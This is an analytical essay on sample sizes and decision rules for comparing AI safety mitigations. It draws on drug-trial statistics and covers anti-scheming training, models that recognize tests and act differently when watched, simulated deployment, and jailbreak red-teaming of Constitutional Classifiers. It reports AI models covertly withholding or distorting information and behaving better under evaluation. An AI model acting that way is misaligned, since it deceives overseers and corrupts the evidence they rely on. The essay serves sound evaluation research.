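Maximum regret also depends on the state space. In the worked design, capping both failure rates at 1% reduced the required sample from 14,450 runs per arm to 460. A critic can say that such a cap is just a crude prior that gives full weight to a rate of 1% and none to 1.1%.

The criticism is fair, but a cap requires much less judgment than a prior. The developer has to defend only one number and can test it against earlier data, whereas a prior also requires probabilities for every value below the cap. If both mitigations have the same cap, it does not affect which one the developer adopts after seeing the data.

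The state space matters less for common outcomes. If doctors in 2020 had ruled out mortality above 30%, the maximum regret of the empirical success rule in a trial of that size would have dropped only from 1.2 deaths per 100 patients to about 1.1.

A lopsided state space causes more trouble. Suppose a doctor is sure that the drugs can save at most one patient in 100 but might kill ten. The largest possible regret from keeping standard care is then one percentage point, so the doctor should require stronger evidence than the empirical success rule does before adopting the drugs. Excluding large benefits but not large harms can bias the choice as much as a biased prior would, so planners should have to justify such a state space as carefully as they would a prior.

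### The prior hidden in the worst case

Bayesians have a more fundamental complaint, which is that the criterion can imply an implausible prior. A rule that minimizes maximum regret is usually also the best rule for some prior, called the least favorable prior, which puts all its weight on the states where the rule does worst. For the Chinese trial, with no limit on the rates, this prior puts mortality at about 52.7% under one treatment and 47.3% under the other, with either treatment equally likely to be the deadlier one, which no doctor believed. Worse, the prior depends on the size of the trial. Quadrupling the number of patients would halve the gap between the two rates, although enrolling more patients is no reason to expect a smaller effect.

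The odd prior still leads to ordinary choices. Kitagawa and colleagues cite Stoye's earlier result that the least favorable prior consists of two equally likely values, one on each side of zero. For every prior of this form, the best rule is to pick the treatment that did better in the trial. The doctor who expected no effect, give or take 2 points, made the same choice with a much more believable prior.

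The sample size, however, does depend on where the points lie. A Bayesian who thinks gaps of 5 points are unlikely will expect less regret from a small trial than the worst case allows, and may want a smaller trial as a result. Sample sizes for the product experiments discussed later are chosen this way.

Savage gave another reason to care about the worst case, even for people who have priors. As Armstrong and colleagues describe it, he imagined a group of specialists who together hold every possible prior and must agree on a rule before seeing the data. Each judges the rule by their own expected loss. The largest of these expected losses equals the rule's maximum risk, since the most pessimistic member is certain that the worst state is the true one. The same holds for regret. In the Chinese trial, every specialist would have expected the empirical success rule to lead to at most 1.2 extra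 deaths per 100 patients. If that number is small enough, none of them will think agreeing to the rule is a serious mistake.

This suits a developer whose safety staff disagree about which mitigation is better and whose regulators and customers have their own opinions. But Savage did not expect every group to accept such a rule. The agreement also has to be binding. After the Chinese trial, the doctor who expected slight harm would have wanted to withdraw from an agreement to follow the lower death count. Writing the decision rule into a plan before the evaluation makes withdrawing harder.

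### Averages that hide bad luck

Regret is an average over imagined repetitions, but a developer usually makes the choice once. Averaging makes the 25% chance of losing 0.4 points in the worked design count as no worse than a certain loss of 0.1 points.

Kitagawa and colleagues propose squaring the loss from a wrong choice before averaging it. The result, mean square regret, equals the square of the average regret plus its variance, so a rule that gambles scores worse than one that loses the same amount steadily. If a rule gives everyone the same treatment, its mean square regret is

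(probability of the wrong choice) × (true gap)²

By this standard, no rule that always treats everyone alike is admissible. The best worst-case performance comes from dividing the population according to the strength of the evidence. If t is the observed gap in standard errors, the share that should receive the treatment that did better is

1 / (1 + e^(−2.46t))

With no observed gap, half the population gets each option. In the Chinese trial t was 0.99, so 92% of later patients would get the drugs and 8% would get standard care. The earlier evaluation, with 3 failures for A and 6 for B, had almost the same t, so 92% of uses would go to A.

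The divided rule gives steadier results, but its average regret is higher. In one of their examples, the true benefit equals one standard error. The empirical success rule then has a 16% chance of losing the whole benefit, while the divided rule has only a 1.4% chance of losing more than 95% of it. The divided rule's average regret is 0.21 times the benefit, compared with 0.16 for the empirical success rule. As with ties, the divided rule is no longer steadier if the developer can deploy only one mitigation and picks it by a random draw.

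Mean square regret appears to require much larger samples. If the square root of its maximum must stay at or below ε, the empirical success rule needs

n = V × 0.166/ε²

which is 5.7 times the sample for ordinary regret. With a rate cap of 1% and an ε of 0.1 points, the normal approximation gives about 2,800 runs per arm instead of 460.

But most of that increase comes from reusing an ε derived for a different criterion. The developer in that example arrived at 0.1 points by accepting a 20% chance of losing half a point. The root mean square loss is then 0.5 × √0.2, or about 0.22 points. With this as ε, the required sample is about 460 runs per arm, the same as before. For a developer who accepts only a 10% chance of losing the target difference, using mean square regret reduces the sample by about two-fifths, if V is the same in both formulas. A developer who switches to mean square regret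 therefore has to derive ε again.

To guarantee the same mean square regret as the divided rule, the empirical success rule needs about 40% more observations, and a one-sided 5% test needs about twelve times as many. The test needs roughly nine times the sample of the empirical success rule, down from 24 times under ordinary regret. Squaring regret narrows the gap because the empirical success rule, like the test, commits everyone to one option, and ordinary regret does not penalize the extra variability this creates.

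Squaring is only one way to express a dislike of large losses. Kitagawa and colleagues connect it to axioms by the economist Takashi Hayashi, which allow any power greater than one, not just two. A developer worried about exceeding a particular number of failures would do better to calculate the chance of that happening.

### Reporting the evidence and leaving the choice to others

All these criteria assume that a trial's purpose is to reach a decision. Armstrong and colleagues recount that the statistician Ronald Fisher rejected this assumption for science. He thought that rules for running a factory had no place in scientific reasoning, and that statistics should summarize data. They also describe a more recent version of this objection by Andrews and Shapiro, in which a researcher reports to readers with different priors and losses. A report that serves all these readers well can differ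 from one that recommends the best single decision.

The Chinese trial is a good argument for this view. A doctor worried about side effects and a doctor with no other treatment to offer could both have used the death counts and the interval. Instead, they were told that the trial had shown no benefit, a verdict based on a threshold neither had chosen. An outside evaluator who publishes failure rates for two mitigations is in a similar position and should report the counts for each.

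But someone still has to choose the number of patients or runs before there is any evidence to report. That choice needs a criterion, even if the researcher leaves every later decision to the readers. A developer who reads the evidence still has to choose which mitigation to ship.

Researchers can also combine reporting and deciding. Armstrong and colleagues, who take no side in the dispute, cite the statistician Lawrence Brown's broader view of decision theory, in which researchers report how a procedure performs without insisting on one criterion for choosing it. Researchers already do this when they state a test's error rate and power, and they could also state its maximum regret. The report on lopinavir–ritonavir could have included the fact that, with a trial of this size, following the lower death count loses at most 1.2 lives per 100 patients on average, while waiting for significance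 can lose as many as 7.3.

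## Drug approval: the case for keeping a significance threshold

*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) typically requires either two successful controlled trials with p-values below 0.05 or one robust multicenter trial with a p-value below 0.005. A drug that only did better than its comparator in a trial doesn't meet this standard, although the empirical success rule would adopt it.

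Defenders of the stricter standard have two good arguments. Regulators may consider the harm from a bad new drug worse than the loss of a good one. A lenient standard would also encourage companies to submit drugs they know are useless.

### How much worse one mistake must be

So far, regret has given equal weight to the failures a developer causes by adopting a worse mitigation and those it fails to prevent by rejecting a better one. *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria* (Tetenov, 2012) lets the planner multiply the regret from wrongly adopting the new option by a factor K, then pick the rule with the lowest maximum weighted regret.

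The best rule adopts the newcomer if its lead exceeds z standard errors. Raising z makes the planner less likely to adopt a worse newcomer and more likely to miss a better one. At the best z, the maximum regrets from these two errors are equal after weighting, so K must equal their ratio before weighting.

For a one-sided 5% test, z is 1.645. If the newcomer is worse by t standard errors, the planner adopts it with probability Φ(−1.645 − t), and

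regret from wrongly adopting = s × t × Φ(−1.645 − t)

The regret from wrongly switching peaks at about 0.0082s, when the newcomer is 0.42 standard errors worse and has a 1.9% chance of adoption. As in the melanoma section, the regret from wrongly keeping the old option peaks at 0.837s, about 102 times as high. A 5% test is therefore the right rule for someone who considers a failure caused by wrongly switching 102 times as bad as one caused by wrongly staying.

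The same calculation gives the test for any other weight. The last column shows how the sample needed to limit the regret of missing a better newcomer to ε compares with the sample for equal weights.

| Weight K on wrongly adopting | Level of the one-sided test | Lead required, in standard errors | Relative sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 34% | 0.41 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 20% | 0.85 | 6.8 |
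| 102 | 5% | 1.645 | 24 |
| 970 | 1% | 2.33 | 55 |

Someone who minds one kind of mistake three times as much as the other should therefore use a 34% test. In the worked design with a 1% rate cap, this weight raises the sample size from 460 to roughly 1,300 runs per arm. In the evaluation where A failed 3 times and B failed 6 times, a developer already using B should switch to A unless K is above about 15.

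A weight of 102 is far higher than the weight of 4 that Armstrong and colleagues derive from a 5% test with 80% power, using losses that ignore the size of a mistake. The weights differ because the 5% error rate applies when the new and old options are equally good, and adopting the new one then does no harm. As the new option gets worse, its chance of passing the test falls quickly. The regret from wrongly adopting it is therefore already tiny at much looser significance levels, and only a very large weight can justify reducing it further.

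### Failures that the evaluation doesn't count

Few people would accept 102 deaths from withholding a better drug to prevent one death from a worse one. A more reasonable reason for caution is that the evaluation may not measure everything that can go wrong. If mitigation B has been in use for years, the developer has probably seen most of the ways it fails. Mitigation A may fail less often on the test prompts but work poorly in languages or long conversations that the test doesn't cover.

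This is a good reason to favor B, but it supports a fixed handicap better than a significance test. Suppose the developer thinks A could cause uncounted failures in an extra 0.2% of uses. A should then have to lead by 0.2 percentage points, however large the evaluation is. With failure rates around 0.3% and 0.6%, a 5% test requires a lead of about 0.5 points after 1,000 runs per arm but only 0.05 points after 100,000. More runs shrink the required lead by reducing noise, but they don't measure the failures that the scorer doesn't count.

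Manski would rather include the neglected harms in the outcome, as with lymphedema in MSLT-II. He proposes the same for warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, because trials have usually treated major bleeding as secondary to stroke. This is the better approach for known side effects. It can't help with harms nobody has thought of, so it is still reasonable to handicap an unfamiliar mitigation somewhat.

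Manski also concedes that a clinician might reasonably put the burden of proof on an innovation when standard care is known to work well. A known record reduces the required sample too. If the developer knows B's failure rate from long use on comparable requests, only A's result is noisy, and the variance V falls from about p_A + p_B to p_A. But the smaller sample doesn't by itself justify weighting the two mistakes differently.

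### How a threshold deters useless drugs

The incentive argument doesn't require regulators to care more about one mistake than the other. It starts from the fact that companies decide which drugs to test. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, models approval as a game:

1. The regulator announces a rule for approving drugs and commits to it.
2. A company that knows how good its drug is decides whether to pay for a trial.
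3. If the trial satisfies the rule, the regulator approves the drug and the company earns a profit.

Suppose the trial costs 1 and approval is worth 20. A drug that is only as good as existing treatment passes a 5% test 5% of the time, so the company's expected return is 0.05 × 20 = 1, which just covers the cost of the trial. A worse drug passes less than 5% of the time and loses money on average, so a company that knows its drug is worse will not run the trial. Under the empirical success rule, a drug that is only as good as existing treatment would pass half the time and bring an average profit of 9, so even a company with a placebo would have a reason to apply.

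In general, the test level that removes the profit from useless drugs is

α = cost of the trial / value of approval

A looser test makes it profitable for companies to submit some harmful drugs, while a stricter one needlessly rejects good drugs and discourages companies from testing some of them.

The same reasoning makes the minimax loss criterion usable. In the last section, doctors following that criterion would never adopt a new drug, whatever the trial showed. If companies with harmful drugs don't apply, the regulator can approve drugs on good evidence without any expected harm in the worst case. The model also explains why the test limits the probability of a wrong approval regardless of how bad the drug is. That probability determines whether applying is profitable.

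Approval need not be all or nothing. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) studies contracts in which the applicant's reward can vary with the evidence. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) explains the earlier paper's central result. To deter applicants with useless products, the average reward for such a product must not exceed the cost of entry. Dividing the reward by that cost then gives an e-value, a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the product is useless. The 5% test is an example, since a useless product has a 5% chance of earning 20 times the cost.

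Chugg and colleagues extend the result to trials that a company can stop whenever it likes. They use a running measure of evidence. For a useless product, this measure has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching 10, and a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If a trial costs 1, the regulator could grant a limited license worth 5 when the measure reaches 10, and a wider one worth another 10 when it reaches 20. A useless product then earns at most 5/10 + 10/20 = 1 on average, which is no more than the trial costs, so the company can't expect to profit by watching the results and stopping at a lucky moment.

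### What the deterrent requires

The regulator has to know the cost of the trial and the value of approval, and both vary greatly. Tetenov (2017), in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, estimates that the final phase of clinical trials costs $119.2 million on average and that approval is worth $802 million on average. The deterrent level is then 14.9%, three times the conventional level. For a drug in the top tenth by sales, approval is worth 5.5 times as much, and the deterrent level falls to 2.7%. These estimates are rough, partly because Tetenov uses average research spending per approved drug, $802 million, in place of average profits, which another study found to be about equal.

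If approval depended on one trial, a 5% test would be stricter than necessary for the average drug and too lenient for a bestseller. A useless drug that would become a bestseller if approved would have a 5% chance of earning $4.4 billion, or about $220 million on average, which is $100 million more than the trial costs. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) criticizes ordinary testing because it doesn't discourage people from testing a drug they know is a placebo. Requiring two trials weakens this incentive, because a useless drug would pass two independent 5% tests only once in 400 attempts.

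A fixed significance level can also deter companies from testing good drugs. Suppose a drug for a rare disease has an 80% chance of passing, but approval is worth only 1.2 times the cost of the trial. The company would expect to get back 96% of what it spends, so it doesn't run the trial. In Hossain and colleagues' model, companies choose the size of their trials, and such missing applications count as errors by the regulator. A threshold of 0.05 in this model fits the median revenues in three drug markets. Tetenov's threshold for an average drug is 0.15, so the right level depends on the model as well as the market.

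The basic model also assumes that applicants know how good their products are. The result still holds under some uncertainty, but *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (Tetenov, 2014) gives a counterexample. A company thinks its product is probably harmful, with a 10% chance of being very good. Approval is worth 10 to the company if the product is good and nothing if it is harmful, and the trial costs 0.5. At the significance level that should deter useless products, the company still expects a profit of 0.34, so companies in this position will apply even though the regulator expects a loss.

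The regulator must also commit to its published threshold, as it does in the model of *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024). If it could change the threshold later, companies might run weak trials in the hope that it would relent.

Finally, every attempt has to cost as much as the first. If one trial of a useless drug isn't profitable, neither are twenty at full price. But the threshold stops deterring the company if repeat trials are cheap. If the first attempt costs 1 and each later one costs 0.1, a company that keeps trying until it passes a 5% test needs 20 attempts on average, so it spends 2.9 to win an approval worth 20.

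### Approving a drug and choosing a treatment

The incentive argument leaves Manski's main criticism of significance tests largely intact, because that criticism concerns doctors' decisions. A doctor who chooses between two approved drugs based on a small difference in death rates won't cause useless drugs to enter the market. Regulators can therefore require a strict test for approval while doctors follow the empirical success rule in the clinic.

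Manski also objects that the theory of hypothesis testing gives no reason for the conventional error rates. Tetenov gives a reason to limit false approvals, but the limit depends on costs and profits and would equal 5% only by coincidence. Tests are also not the only possible way to deter unwanted applications. Tetenov mentions a 2013 proposal by Manski for regulators to approve some applications at random, based on their readily observable characteristics, partly for this purpose.

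### Choosing for oneself and persuading an auditor

A team choosing between its own two mitigations is mostly in the doctor's position. It bears the consequences of a bad choice, can see every run, and has no reason to mislead itself about which mitigation is better. If both are new, neither has a record that would justify favoring it, so the team can use the empirical success rule. If one is established, the team can still use that rule or give the established mitigation a small advantage for the reasons above.

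People within a large company are more likely to have conflicting interests, and Chugg and colleagues give internal experimentation platforms at technology companies as one example. An engineer whose promotion depends on getting mitigation A adopted may rerun the evaluation until A comes out ahead. Management can prevent this more easily than a regulator could, by having someone else run the evaluation once under a rule written in advance.

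The incentive argument applies much more directly to a developer who wants an outside auditor to certify that a new mitigation is better than the old one. The developer knows more than the auditor, chooses what to submit, and profits from approval. Evaluations are also cheap compared with clinical trials. If an evaluation costs $50,000 and certification is worth $50 million, the deterrent level is 0.1%, so the new mitigation must beat the old one by 3.09 standard errors. Detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power then takes about 9,200 runs per arm, compared with 3,679 for a 5% test.

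The auditor could instead charge for each attempt. A fee of $2.5 million, one-twentieth of the value of certification, would make a 5% test sufficient, though it might also exclude small developers with good mitigations. Without a fee, the auditor could run the evaluation itself on prompts the developer hasn't seen and limit the number of attempts. These measures matter more than the exact threshold because a developer who can secretly repeat a cheap evaluation will eventually pass almost any test.

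Certifying a system once doesn't stop its developer from weakening it later. Chugg and colleagues cite work by Velasevic and others on contracts that protect users when an AI provider secretly substitutes a worse model. Those contracts use tests that remain valid however often someone checks the results.

### Non-inferiority margins

A developer may be willing to adopt a new mitigation that fails slightly more often than the established one if it has another advantage, such as lower cost or faster answers. In a non-inferiority test, the developer sets a margin m, the largest increase in the failure rate it will accept, and adopts the new mitigation only if the data rule out a larger increase. Otherwise, it keeps the established one.

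If the newcomer is A and the established mitigation is B, the sample size formula is

n = (z_α + z_β)² × V / (m − (p_A − p_B))²

Suppose both mitigations have a true failure rate of 1% and the margin is 0.5 percentage points. Then V is 0.0198, and a one-sided 5% test with 80% power needs 6.183 × 0.0198 / 0.005², or about 4,900 runs per arm. If A's true rate is only 0.5% and B's is still 1%, A is one percentage point below the 1.5% limit set by the margin, and about 920 runs per arm are enough. Showing that A is superior at those rates would take four times as many.

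With 4,900 runs per arm, suppose B fails 49 times. The three rules then require different results from A:

- A 5% test for superiority adopts A if it fails 34 times or fewer.
- The empirical success rule adopts A if it fails 48 times or fewer, and tosses a coin at 49.
- The non-inferiority test adopts A if it fails 56 times or fewer.

If failures were all that mattered, the non-inferiority rule would have a maximum regret of about 0.09 percentage points in this example, compared with 0.03 for the empirical success rule. The non-inferiority rule makes sense only if A's other advantages are worth some extra failures, and the margin should equal the increase in failures they are worth. In MSLT-II, avoiding lymphedema was worth between 3.6 and 4.8 points of survival on Manski and Tetenov's scale, which would have been a natural margin for observation. A developer who trusts such a valuation and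 weighs both mistakes equally can adopt A if its observed excess failure rate is below the margin m. Requiring a significance test as well is for people who distrust the new mitigation or whoever is promoting it.

An auditor's margin also determines which inferior products are worth submitting. With the same 4,900 runs per arm, a new product that fails in 1.25% of runs would pass about a third of the time. If approval is worth 20 times the cost of the evaluation, its developer will apply. An auditor should therefore set a margin only if it is willing to approve products that are worse by nearly that amount.

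When failures are rare, a margin that looks small in percentage points can allow a large relative increase, as with the 3-point standard in *SafeStart*. Small losses can also accumulate when each new mitigation is compared only with the previous one. Four replacements, each half a point worse than the last, would raise the failure rate from 1% to 3%. The developer can prevent this by comparing every new mitigation with the original.

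## Anti-scheming training: comparing failure rates below one per cent

An AI model schemes if it pretends to share its developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside group that tests AI models, published a study of training meant to prevent this. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), the training cut the rate of scheming-like behavior from 13% to 0.4% in the model o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

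Detecting falls this large takes fewer than 100 runs per arm. Finding out which of two such mitigations is better can take tens of thousands, and the answer may still be wrong if the model behaves differently in the test than in real use.

### How the study counted covert actions

Because nobody can observe a model's secret aims directly, the researchers counted covert actions, defined as "deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information". They judged whether an action was deliberate partly by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. OpenAI normally hides this reasoning from outsiders but gave Apollo access for the study. OpenAI acknowledges that the results depend on how accurately the reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

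The researchers started with the versions of o3 and o4-mini that customers were already using. According to a talk on the study, *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, these models had already been through a lot of alignment training. The researchers then applied deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to read a set of written principles and reason about them before acting. The first principle forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Others require the model to report violations, and to refuse the task and alert someone if it cannot comply.

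The tests consisted of 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, which are simulated situations where the model works on a task. Different researchers built them independently of the training environments to check whether the training carried over to unfamiliar situations.

OpenAI's summary doesn't give the number of runs, so its readers cannot calculate a margin of error. If 0.4% means 4 failures in 1,000 independent runs, the 95% Wilson interval is 0.16% to 1.02%. If it means 40 in 10,000, the interval is 0.29% to 0.54%.

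OpenAI also tested the training on Chat Deception, an internal set of conversations representative of real use, where deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI warns against comparing this result directly with the others, because it measured deception differently here, and says it does not fully understand why the reduction was smaller.

### Does it work, and which is better?

The table applies the power formula to the published rates, with 80% power and a two-sided 5% test. The last row compares two hypothetical mitigations that a developer might apply to one model, with failure rates of 0.4% and 0.3%. The study reported these rates for different models that had the same kind of training, and did not make this comparison itself.

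| Comparison | Failure rates | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| o3 before and after training | 13% and 0.4% | 58 |
| o4-mini before and after training | 8.7% and 0.3% | 92 |
| Chat Deception before and after training | 31.4% and 14.2% | 90 |
| Two mitigations that both work | 0.4% and 0.3% | 54,700 |

With 58 runs per arm, the developer can expect seven or eight covert actions from the original o3 and probably none from the trained one. (Fisher's exact test would need about 65 runs per arm.) Showing which of the two mitigations is better takes over 900 times as many runs, because their failure rates differ by only 0.1 percentage points, compared with 12.6 between the original and trained o3.

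A developer who only needs to choose between the two mitigations can use a smaller sample. If the developer accepts a 20% chance of missing the 0.1-point difference, the tolerable shortfall is ε = 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0002, or 200 extra failures per million uses. The method of the worked design shows that the empirical success rule meets this limit with about 5,200 runs per arm, provided neither mitigation fails in more than 0.4% of runs. With failure rates of 0.4% and 0.3%, the developer would expect about 21 failures from one mitigation and 16 from the other, and would choose the worse one about 19% of the time.

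The number of runs required again depends heavily on the rate cap. A cap of 1% raises it to about 14,000, and without a cap it is about 361,000. The published 0.4% is an estimate, and if it came from 1,000 runs, the upper end of the interval would be about 1%, so the developer should plan for 14,000 runs.

These figures also assume independent runs. With 180 environments, repeating each one many times gives at most 180/ρ effective runs, where ρ is the correlation between runs in the same environment. To get 5,200 effective runs, ρ must be below about 0.035. The correlation for covert actions might well be higher, since some environments elicit them far more often than others. The developer would then need more environments, unless pairing the runs removes much of the shared variation.

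Developers can do tens of thousands of runs when the tasks already exist. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks taken from employees' use of Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Such behavior is a broader category than covert actions, and the two models differ in much more than one mitigation. With 54,000 independent runs per arm, a test would have 80% power to detect a halving of the flag rate if the older model's rate was at least about 0.09%.

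### Uses that the test doesn't represent

All these sample sizes assume that the test represents later use. As the melanoma section mentioned, the guarantee weakens if the test never samples a fraction κ of later uses. The bound from Manski and Tetenov is

maximum regret ≤ (1 − κ) × (maximum regret on uses like the test) + κ × (range of outcomes)

More runs reduce only the first term. For failure rates, the range of outcomes is 1, because in the worst case one mitigation always fails outside the test and the other never does. Guaranteeing ε = 0.0002 therefore requires κ below 0.0002, however many runs the developer does. The test must cover all but one use in 5,000, which is much harder than covering all but one in 100, as a tolerance of one percentage point required.

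Mitigations that fail this rarely in a test are unlikely to fail every time outside it. If the developer can justify a cap c on both failure rates outside the test, those rates can differ by at most c, and the extra term becomes κc. The table keeps the 0.4% cap for uses like the test and varies the cap for other uses. Its last column assumes that the test misses one use in 1,000.

| Cap outside the test | κ that uses up the whole tolerance | Runs per arm if κ = 0.1% |
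|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02% | No number is enough |
| 13% | 0.15% | 45,000 |
| 1% | 2% | 5,800 |
| 0.4% | 5% | 5,400 |

The 13% row is for a developer who fears that a mitigation might do nothing in unfamiliar situations, leaving the model at o3's original rate. The missing uses then take up about two-thirds of the tolerance, so the sample has to be almost nine times as large.

The test results cannot provide a cap on the failure rate outside the test. The developer needs other evidence, such as failure counts from monitoring real use, or a reason to think that the mitigation works the same way everywhere. A new mitigation has no failure counts from real use, so its cap depends mostly on argument.

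The bound is cautious, but no decision rule can remove the problem. If A and B fail equally often on uses like the test, the results can't show which is better on other uses. Any rule the developer follows will therefore, in some case, pick the worse one at least half the time, so maximum regret is at least κc/2. With a 13% cap and a κ of 0.4%, that is 0.00026, which exceeds the tolerance even before allowing for noise.

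More runs can even increase regret. Suppose A is very slightly better than B on uses like the test but much worse on the others. In a small evaluation, noise gives the developer a fair chance of picking B, the better choice overall. As the sample grows, the developer becomes more likely to pick A, and regret rises toward κc.

### Models that recognize a test

A test can also be unrepresentative because the model recognizes it as a test. In the 2025 study, researchers edited the models' chains of thought and found that covert actions increased when they removed reasoning about being evaluated and decreased when they inserted it. Models recognized tests more often after the anti-scheming training, and ordinary training to improve capabilities had a similar effect. OpenAI concludes that this increased awareness may explain part of the fall in covert actions, and that models might scheme more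 in realistic situations.

This can mislead a developer comparing two mitigations. Suppose the model never takes a covert action when it recognizes a test and takes one in 0.5% of runs when it doesn't, whichever mitigation it has. If it recognizes the test in 20% of runs under B and 40% under A, the measured failure rates are

B: 0.8 × 0.5% = 0.4%
A: 0.6 × 0.5% = 0.3%

An evaluation with 55,000 runs per arm will probably confirm that these rates differ, although the mitigations are equally good in real use.

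Now suppose that A is actually worse, with a 0.6% failure rate when the model doesn't recognize the test, but that the model recognizes it in half of A's runs. The measured rates are again 0.4% for B and 0.3% for A. With 5,200 runs per arm, the developer wrongly chooses A about 80% of the time. With 55,000, the developer does so 99.7% of the time.

The numbers in this example are invented, and the actual effect of awareness is disputed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested, and work by Nayan and colleagues suggesting that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. The bias can also go the other way. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave badly because it has worked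 out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

The effect of awareness on κ depends on what one counts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured awareness in another OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, using several conventional evaluations, including the scheming tests from the 2025 study. They gave a separate copy of GPT-5.2 complete records of the model's runs and asked it whether each came from a test. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the test runs as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. If the model behaved differently whenever it could tell it was in a test, its behaviour in about 95% of real use would differ from its behaviour in the test. Even with a 0.4% cap outside the test, κc would be 0.0038, or 19 times the tolerance.

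But a model that can identify a test when asked may not think about being tested during a task. In the two groups of alignment evaluations, GPT-5.2's reasoning explicitly mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. By this measure, at least 73% of the test runs showed no sign of awareness and may still be informative about real use.

Awareness also isn't a problem if the model would be equally suspicious in deployment. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that some tasks are so unusual and high-stakes that a model may reasonably suspect a test whenever it encounters them. If the same tasks occur equally often in deployment, the evaluation remains a reasonable guide to behavior there. κ should therefore be the fraction of real uses in which the model would behave in ways the test didn't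 sample. The share of test runs with signs of awareness is only indirect evidence of κ.

A developer comparing A and B should at least report the share of runs in which the model showed awareness of being tested under each. If the shares are similar, awareness is less likely to explain the difference between the failure rates. If they differ, the developer could compare only the runs without signs of awareness, which would correctly favor B in the example above. That comparison fails if the model recognizes tests without mentioning it, or if the tasks that arouse no suspicion are also the least tempting.

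The news site Forkast reports that Apollo found signs that GPT-6 Astra recognized it was being tested in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort. If the model never misbehaved in those samples, its failure rate in the others would be 1.7 times the measured rate. According to the news site Transformer, Astra writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models, so it may recognize more tests than Apollo could detect. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior in these tests were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction.

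### How far test prompts are from real use

A test can miss much of real use even if the model never recognizes that it is being tested. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. On two measures of textual similarity, the test prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 against one another but only about 0.06 against the real queries.

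These scores can't be converted into κ, because two prompts can look different and cause the same behavior, or differ by a few words that decide whether a mitigation fails. Kaur also points out that the real queries were mostly ordinary. The test prompts may resemble real attacks much more closely, but there is no large public collection of attacks to check this against. The comparison still shows that a developer has to justify applying the results to ordinary use. Without some assumption linking the test prompts to real queries, even a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment.

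Williams and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they compared test results with what happened after release. Over three successive GPT-5 releases, they found 13 cases in which the rate of a type of prohibited content in real use rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test prompts, chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave, predicted the direction of the change in only 7 of the 13. In three of the other six, neither the old nor the new model failed on any test prompt. Someone who chose between the models by these results and tossed a coin on ties would pick the better one in 8.5 of the 13 cases on average.

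Their alternative, simulated deployment, predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 cases. It takes real conversations with an earlier model, cuts each one off after one of the user's messages, and has the new model write the next reply. Because the conversations are real, they also give the new model little sign that it is being tested. On each of three measures of test awareness, the rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use.

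The method is less reliable when the tolerance is as small as 0.0002, or 20 failures in 100,000 replies. Its worst error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted this in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2. For harassment, it predicted 36.5 against an actual 63.4. Both errors exceed the tolerance. A developer can't assume that such errors affect A and B equally and so cancel in the comparison.

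Most of the large errors arose because the simulation did not reproduce the real software environment closely enough. Better engineering might remove them, but replaying more conversations would not. Simulated deployment also provides little information about uses that don't exist yet. If a new model can do things its predecessor could not, the old conversations may never prompt the failures that come with those abilities, and κ stays above zero however many conversations the developer replays.

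## Constitutional Classifiers: counting refusals as well as failures

Choosing between filters requires counting the harmless requests they refuse as well as the harmful answers they let through, because counting failures alone would favor a filter that refuses every request. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are language models trained to recognize dangerous content, such as help with chemical weapons. Their training examples are generated from written rules about what to allow and what to forbid. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that an early prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts to defeat it but refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site.

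The same paper presents a practical version focused on chemical weapons, which raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that adds about 1% to computing costs.

### Three measures for each filter

To test the filters, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. A jailbreak counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Cunningham and colleagues publish the counts without intervals, and the table adds exact Poisson intervals.

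| System | Vulnerabilities and red-team queries | Rate per million queries (95% interval) | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 13 in 695,000 | 18.7 (10.0 to 32.0) | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 8.8 (1.1 to 32.0) | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9 to 20.5) | 0.036% | 27.8 |
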